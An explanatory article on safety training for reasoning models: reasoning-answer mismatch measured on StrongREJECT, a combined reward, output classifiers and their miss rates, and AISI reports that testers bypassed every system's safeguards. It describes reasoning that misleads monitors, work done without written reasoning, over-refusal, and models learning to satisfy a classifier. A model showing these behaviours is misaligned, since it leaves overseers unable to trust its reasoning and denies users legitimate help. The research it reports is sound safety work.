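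On StrongREJECT's harmful requests, the reasoning and the answer differed in safety in 26.2% of cases for a 14-billion-parameter R1 model and in none for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. On requests from SafeChain, the rates for five models ranged from 5.8% to 22.4%. When the researchers supplied a misleading opening for the reasoning, the rate rose in nine of ten comparisons. Unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer was more common than the reverse.

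Zhou and colleagues call this mismatch deceptive, but the measurements don't show any intention to deceive. A model might explore how to fulfil a request before deciding against it. The mismatch is still a problem because anyone monitoring the reasoning would misjudge what the model was about to do, and the user may be able to read the reasoning.

They argue that the cause is a reward that depends only on the answer, and propose one that covers both. For a harmful request with N sentences of reasoning, k of which come before the first one that recognises the harm,

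reward = ½ × reasoning safety × (1 − k/N) + ½ × answer safety

If a model recognises the harm after two of ten sentences and both safety scores are 1, it earns 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.9. Because this is a weighted sum, a model can earn points without giving a safe answer. A model that reasons perfectly but gives a harmful answer earns 0.5, the same as one that never recognises the harm in its reasoning but answers safely.

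Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer slightly reduced the share of safe answers. In an 8-billion-parameter model given misleading openings, the reasoning and answer agreed in 85.3% of cases, up from 70.9% with a reward for the answer alone, but the share of safe answers fell from 99.4% to 97.4%. Without such openings, agreement was almost the same under both rewards (96.4% and 96.3%), and the reward for the answer alone produced more safe answers (98.8% against 95.4%). That reward also raised agreement from 85.0% in the untrained model, so grading only the answer does not necessarily leave the reasoning inconsistent with it, at least on ordinary requests.

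The new reward reduced over-refusal in that model. The model's helpfulness score on XSTest rose from 66.5 to 88.0, compared with 76.0 with the other reward. In the 14-billion-parameter model, which already scored 92.7, the difference was negligible.

Methods that rely on written reasoning are also limited because a model can do some of its work without writing it down, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it planned its rhymes. A capable model may need no written reasoning to produce an acrostic or use a list of required words. Training could still teach it to judge harm internally, but developers would have less reasoning to inspect or reward. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) argues in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that the safety of advanced systems increasingly depends on being able to audit them before deployment, monitor them in use and investigate incidents.

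### A separate classifier for the finished answer

Developers can also have a second model, a classifier, read the request and the answer together before the user receives the answer. The classifier does not have to write in rhyme or acrostic form, so following such a rule cannot interfere with its judgment in the way the form-over-meaning hypothesis describes. It also reads the complete answer, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku had to start answering the acrostic puzzle before it had spelled out the key word.

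Either part can be misleading alone, as with a schema and its output. The same list of cleaning products could be a harmless shopping list or a recipe for a dangerous mixture.

Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. If the model complied with every request, the classifier would stop nine of the ten unsafe answers and block about 100 harmless ones. If the model refused eight of the harmful requests, only two unsafe answers would reach the classifier, and on average 0.2 would get through. If the model refused none, a stricter classifier could let through as few unsafe answers only by blocking many more harmless ones.

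This calculation assumes that the classifier is as accurate on the model's failures as on other answers, which is doubtful for constrained tasks because an unusual form can mislead both the model and the classifier. With the 36% miss rate that Eiras and colleagues found for stories, 0.72 unsafe answers would get through instead of 0.2. A classifier may also be worse at recognizing harm than the model it protects. On one set of persuasive prompts, Zhao and colleagues detected harm far more often from the model's internal activity than with Llama Guard 3.

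A classifier that only allows or blocks answers can't improve them. It could block the advertisement for bleach and ammonia, but it couldn't write a safe verse in its place, warn the user about the gas, or correct the bicycle owner's spelling without supplying the missing step. Those responses depend on the model's own judgment of harm.

Researchers also use classifiers in training, which can make results look better than they are. Pathmanathan and Huang used the same Llama Guard model to filter training examples, reward answers and measure success. A model trained this way may learn what Llama Guard classifies as safe as well as what is actually safe. Checking the final results with other graders, as *HIPO* did with three, reduces this risk.

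AISI's tests of systems with all their protections in place give some idea of how well those protections work together. According to the British government's December 2025 announcement of the results, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, testers could still get past the safeguards of every system. But finding a method that worked across many kinds of harmful request took them several hours, compared with minutes for the previous generation of models.
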